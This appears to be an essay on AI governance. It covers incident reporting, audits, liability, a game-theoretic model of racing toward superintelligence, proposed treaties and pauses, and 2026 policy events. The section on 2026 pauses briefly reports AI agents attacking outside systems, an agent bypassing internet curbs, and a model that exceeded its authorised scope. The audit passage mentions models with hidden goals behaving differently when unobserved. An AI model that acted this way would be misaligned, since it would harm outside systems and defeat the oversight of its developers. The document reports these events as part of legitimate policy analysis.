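In a short article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Seth Baum (2016) proposed that people worried about present AI and those worried about future AI should cooperate. He said AI researchers should aim to benefit society instead of improving AI for its own sake, study how to make AI safe, and help governments regulate it. His technical example was a machine that causes harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal. People want a military drone to attack terrorists without killing civilians, and they want a superintelligence to trade shares without attacking anyone. Both cases require methods for preventing unwanted side effects.

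Much of what Baum wanted has happened, with disappointing results. Large companies now employ many alignment researchers, but alignment alone doesn't prevent deliberate misuse.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested a less ambitious form of cooperation, based on the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both want independent inspections of AI systems without agreeing on which danger is worse.

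In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Kokotajlo and others who expect very fast progress joined Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, in supporting transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The two groups still disagree about how soon AI will transform the world, so this is the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas had in mind.

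Incident reporting would require companies to tell a public body when their systems fail, so that it could investigate and warn others. Aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. But a reporting law addresses both existential risk and present harms only if it covers both kinds of incident. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, but it doesn't require an employer to report that a hiring program has rejected thousands of applicants because of their names.

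Audits for present harms and for existential risk can share inspectors and legal powers, though the tests differ. An auditor can check a hiring program for bias by comparing how often it recommends equally qualified men and women. Checking an advanced model for hidden goals requires much deeper access, because the auditor must find out how the model behaves when it seems to be unobserved. A law that gave auditors only the access they need to check for bias would do little about loss of control.

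Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. It works best for harms with identifiable victims and fails for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. It also works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make its developer pay extra damages. Lawsuits over present harms would then discourage companies from running larger risks.

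### Where people have to choose

Other measures help with one concern but make the other worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models openly. A developer can't take back a released model from someone who wants to use it to make a weapon. But independent researchers use open models to look for bias, and small companies use them to compete with large ones, so strict limits could reduce transparency and strengthen monopolies. A reasonable compromise would restrict only models with proven dangerous abilities, but regulators would first need reliable tests for those abilities.

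Security measures cause a similar conflict. Restricting access to a company's most capable model makes it harder to steal, but also harder for outside researchers to check. Monitoring everyone who uses AI for biology might stop a terrorist, but it would also give governments and companies another way to watch innocent people.

Deploying AI quickly for growth can worsen both present harms and existential risk. It gives displaced workers less time to find other jobs and developers less time to find out whether their systems are safe. Both concerns have to be weighed against the benefits of cheaper services or earlier medical treatment. But moving quickly doesn't always worsen both. A company could deploy existing AI quickly in offices while delaying more capable systems, which would increase the pressure on workers without adding much existential risk. It could also build the more capable systems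 quickly and keep them for its own research, where they would threaten few jobs at first but might be much harder for anyone outside the company to stop.

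## Whether to race, slow down, prohibit or choose a narrower goal

Several companies and at least two governments each decide for themselves when to launch superintelligence, and one that holds back may let another take the lead.

### Why rivals may race when both would rather wait

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race to build superintelligence or to pause. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses keeps working, but slowly enough that it would not lose control if it won. Without a catastrophe, the winner's payoff is 1, and the loser's is 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state's payoff is −C.

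The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally strong states, using the lower of the paper's two levels of technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 82% chance. C is 1, so a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
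| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 0.28, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and governments can end up in one even when they fully understand the danger.

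Companies face much the same choice. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

### When restraint pays

Suppose B pauses. By racing, A raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, a gain of 0.318. It also creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe (15% of 82%), in which it loses the prize, worth 1, and suffers the cost C as well. Pausing is therefore better for A when

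0.123 × (1 + C) > 0.318

This means C must be above about 1.6. The next table shows how the best choice changes as a catastrophe gets worse.

| C | Both pause | Race while the other pauses | Pause while the other races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

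When C is 3, each state should race if it expects the other to race and pause if it expects the other to pause, so a joint pause would last if they trusted each other. When C is above about 8.9, each state should pause even if its rival doesn't.

Earlier estimates of the stakes give very different values of C. In Jones's model with γ = 2, infinite wealth raises utility from 6 to 7 and extinction lowers it to 0, so C is 6. For someone who would gain 1,360 years of life from a successful launch and lose 40 from a failed one, C is only 0.03. A value that low favors racing if only the winner benefits, but people in both countries could benefit from a cure, whichever country found it. Roussel and colleagues account for this with W, the share of the prize that only the winner gets. Multiplying the 0.318 by W shows that if W is below about 0.39, a joint pause is stable even when C is zero, because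 governments have little reason to race for benefits they would share anyway.

A state with a large lead loses less by pausing. If it would win 90% of the time when it and its rival made the same choice, it should pause for any C above about 1, since it would still win two times in three against a rival that raced. But racing while the leader paused would raise the rival's chance of winning from 10% to 33%, so the rival should keep racing until C reached about 3.7.

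The model supports careful development more than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. If a joint halt instead meant that neither state won and each got 0, a state that was sure to win by breaking the halt would gain by breaking it unless C were above 5.7.

States also act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order and the AI safety institutes founded around that time. President Trump has since revoked the order, so the trend is less clear than they suggest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but readers can check the paper's formulas themselves.

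### What a race puts at risk

The model also leaves out war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its own AI.

They think a race could cause war partly because AI systems are harder for governments to compare than missile stockpiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government that saw an intelligence explosion begin in a rival country might also attack before the rival gained a decisive advantage. Although it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless, the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where war is already possible.

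Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that it is. If American officials wrongly believe this story, they could turn the case where C is 3 from a joint pause into a race. Public behaviour is weak evidence of secret plans, though, and the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

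Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead, part of which it could then use to work on safety. This would help only if China didn't attack first and the American government chose to use the lead that way. Sharing safety research depends less on such assumptions, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

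### A prohibition, and how to check it

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. Given how much experts disagree now, a demanding test of consensus could keep the ban in place for a very long time.

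In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how a ban might work. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify halting development for decades if necessary, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks, for instance in the nuclear industry. The United States and China would lead the agreement, because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

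The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This is a strict limit, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build safe systems for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars.

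Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by watching chips. Governments would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only a week or two to perform 10²².

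The treaty would also restrict research, which is harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could match what a run at the limit achieves today. They therefore propose that governments interview AI researchers and use intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes this more practical, but a few people with a good idea are much easier to hide than a data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

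If these problems are manageable, the treaty could gain a lot of time. Its proponents accept that it would delay useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that governments could abuse. They also accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it, and they propose starting with measures that build trust.

### How a pause could go wrong

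Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or continue in secret. If a ban exempted national security, armies might take over the work, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Governments that signed an agreement might cheat, or come into conflict over suspected cheating.

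Once in place, a pause could also cause a recession, prolong the dangers of existing AI, or require a system of control that a dictator could later use. A short pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If large training runs stopped but algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same result would take only 1/243 as much computing after five years. AI might then advance in one dangerous leap when the pause ended.

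Preventing one hazard can make another worse. The proposed treaty restricts research partly to avoid a leap in AI capabilities, but enforcing that restriction requires monitoring researchers as well as chips. A treaty without a military exemption would keep armies from taking over the work, but it would also leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban lasted too long.

The remaining hazards are political. For example, companies might respond to campaigners by playing down the risks, and people who warned of danger might lose credibility if nothing bad happened. There is now some evidence against the second possibility. Developers ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed, yet warnings about AI had far more influential supporters in 2026 than in 2023.

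Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list of ways a pause could do harm can't show that it would do more harm than good, and one could write an equally long list for a race. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause and use up its lead on safety work, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But a pause that ends then may be far too short.

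Supporters of the treaty also disagree with Bostrom about when to stop. He wants most of the delay to come after AGI exists. Scher and colleagues want to stop before then, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require much more intrusive checks than controlling training. Researchers would learn more from a late pause, but only if a pause were still possible.

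### Slowing down without stopping

Slower development is a more modest demand than a ban, and in 2026 it gained support inside the industry. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate.

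ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having evaluators and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This was the easiest step for a company to take alone, because evaluators can discover a danger without slowing anyone down. Coordination between companies would do more to stop a race, but it might need government approval because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

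The companies did pause some work that year, in response to their agents' attacks on outside systems:

- OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.
- In September it went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
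- It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).
- Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

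These pauses show that a company will slow down somewhat after a failure. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after announcing its broadest pause, whereas the pause in Bostrom's example lasts 16 months. No company agreed to wait for another, so these pauses are little evidence that companies could sustain a joint slowdown while their competitors gained on them.

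Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown when he pointed to his own company's delay of a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If each company reliably delays its dangerous models, a slowdown would mostly hold back the safe ones. But as the payoff table shows, a company can judge its own interests correctly and still make everyone worse off by going ahead.

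The White House is more firmly opposed. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which in the model amounts to setting W at 1 and giving C little weight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

### Choosing a narrower goal

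Developers could also aim for something other than AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, while less general systems can already make workers more productive. He thinks a company will pay far more to replace an employee than to give her a better tool.

Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes building tools that lack at least one of these. A program that predicts protein shapes can be superhuman without being general or acting on its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. Such tools would be easier to control because people would still choose the goals or limit what the system could do.

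But a developer can sometimes add the missing property easily. A chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy, but the same model becomes an agent when someone connects it to other software and tells it to keep working. A rule about finished products would therefore miss much of the danger, so Aguirre also wants legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to the goal itself. It argues that the lack of an agreed definition hides disagreements about what is worth building, and that the goal lets researchers put off deciding what a general system is for and who should benefit. The paper recommends several specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. Specific goals would make progress easier to judge, since researchers can test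 whether a system detects cancer better but can't test whether it is closer to an undefined AGI. They would not by themselves remove the danger, because a company could pursue a precise goal, such as automating AI research, and still cause an intelligence explosion.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a drastic choice is necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that businesses and public services will take decades to adopt AI fully, as they did with electricity, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to prevent certain systems from being built, partly because strict controls could concentrate power in a few companies. The economic evidence so far is consistent with slow adoption. But their argument is less reassuring about AI research, where adoption can be very fast because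 the company that develops a system is also its customer.

A narrower goal is more attractive the more of the benefit it can deliver. Suppose narrow tools could deliver a fraction f of the benefit B without existential risk. Building superintelligence would then be the better choice only if its risk were below

(1 − f) × B/(B + L)

If B and L are equal, the cut-off is 50% when narrow tools deliver nothing and 25% when they deliver half. These figures apply if the choice is permanent. If people could use narrow tools now and build superintelligence later, the case for waiting would be stronger.

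Narrow systems can probably deliver much of the medical benefit. AI already helps radiologists find more cancers, and two developers of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. Similar tools could help design vaccines, materials and cleaner sources of power, or tutor children. If such tools helped people live longer, people would also lose less by waiting for superintelligence.

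Narrow tools seem much less likely to bring progress as fast as Amodei predicts, because they don't plan research themselves and would leave most of the weak links in the economy in place. They also aren't always safe, as the drug-discovery system that proposed chemical weapons showed.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order and an accord with "super intelligence" in their titles, but neither limits how capable an AI system may become. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes the words federal agencies use and puts no duties on companies. For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition as artificial intelligence, so it covers far more than superintelligence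 in Bostrom's sense. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could make law. If Congress adopted a very broad one, a ban on "super intelligence" could be mistaken for a ban on AI in general.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more practical. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists an internal team and an external auditor among the safeguards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to have the team and auditor in place by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by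 31 January 2027. The milestones CNA lists don't include a duty to stop if an auditor finds a model dangerous.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place. An American law could not bind China, so unless the two countries reached an agreement, the United States might lose its lead without preventing superintelligence.

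Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. These talks could help build the trust that a joint pause needs when C is around 3, but they fall far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

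In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people might lose control of it. According to Common Dreams, he questioned whether superintelligence is inevitable and wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The statistician Will Fithian, who had re-examined METR's time horizons, pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian himself wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China. Wang's call for the whole industry to change makes more sense if he thinks other companies would keep racing, because a company that paused alone could then get the worst result in the table.
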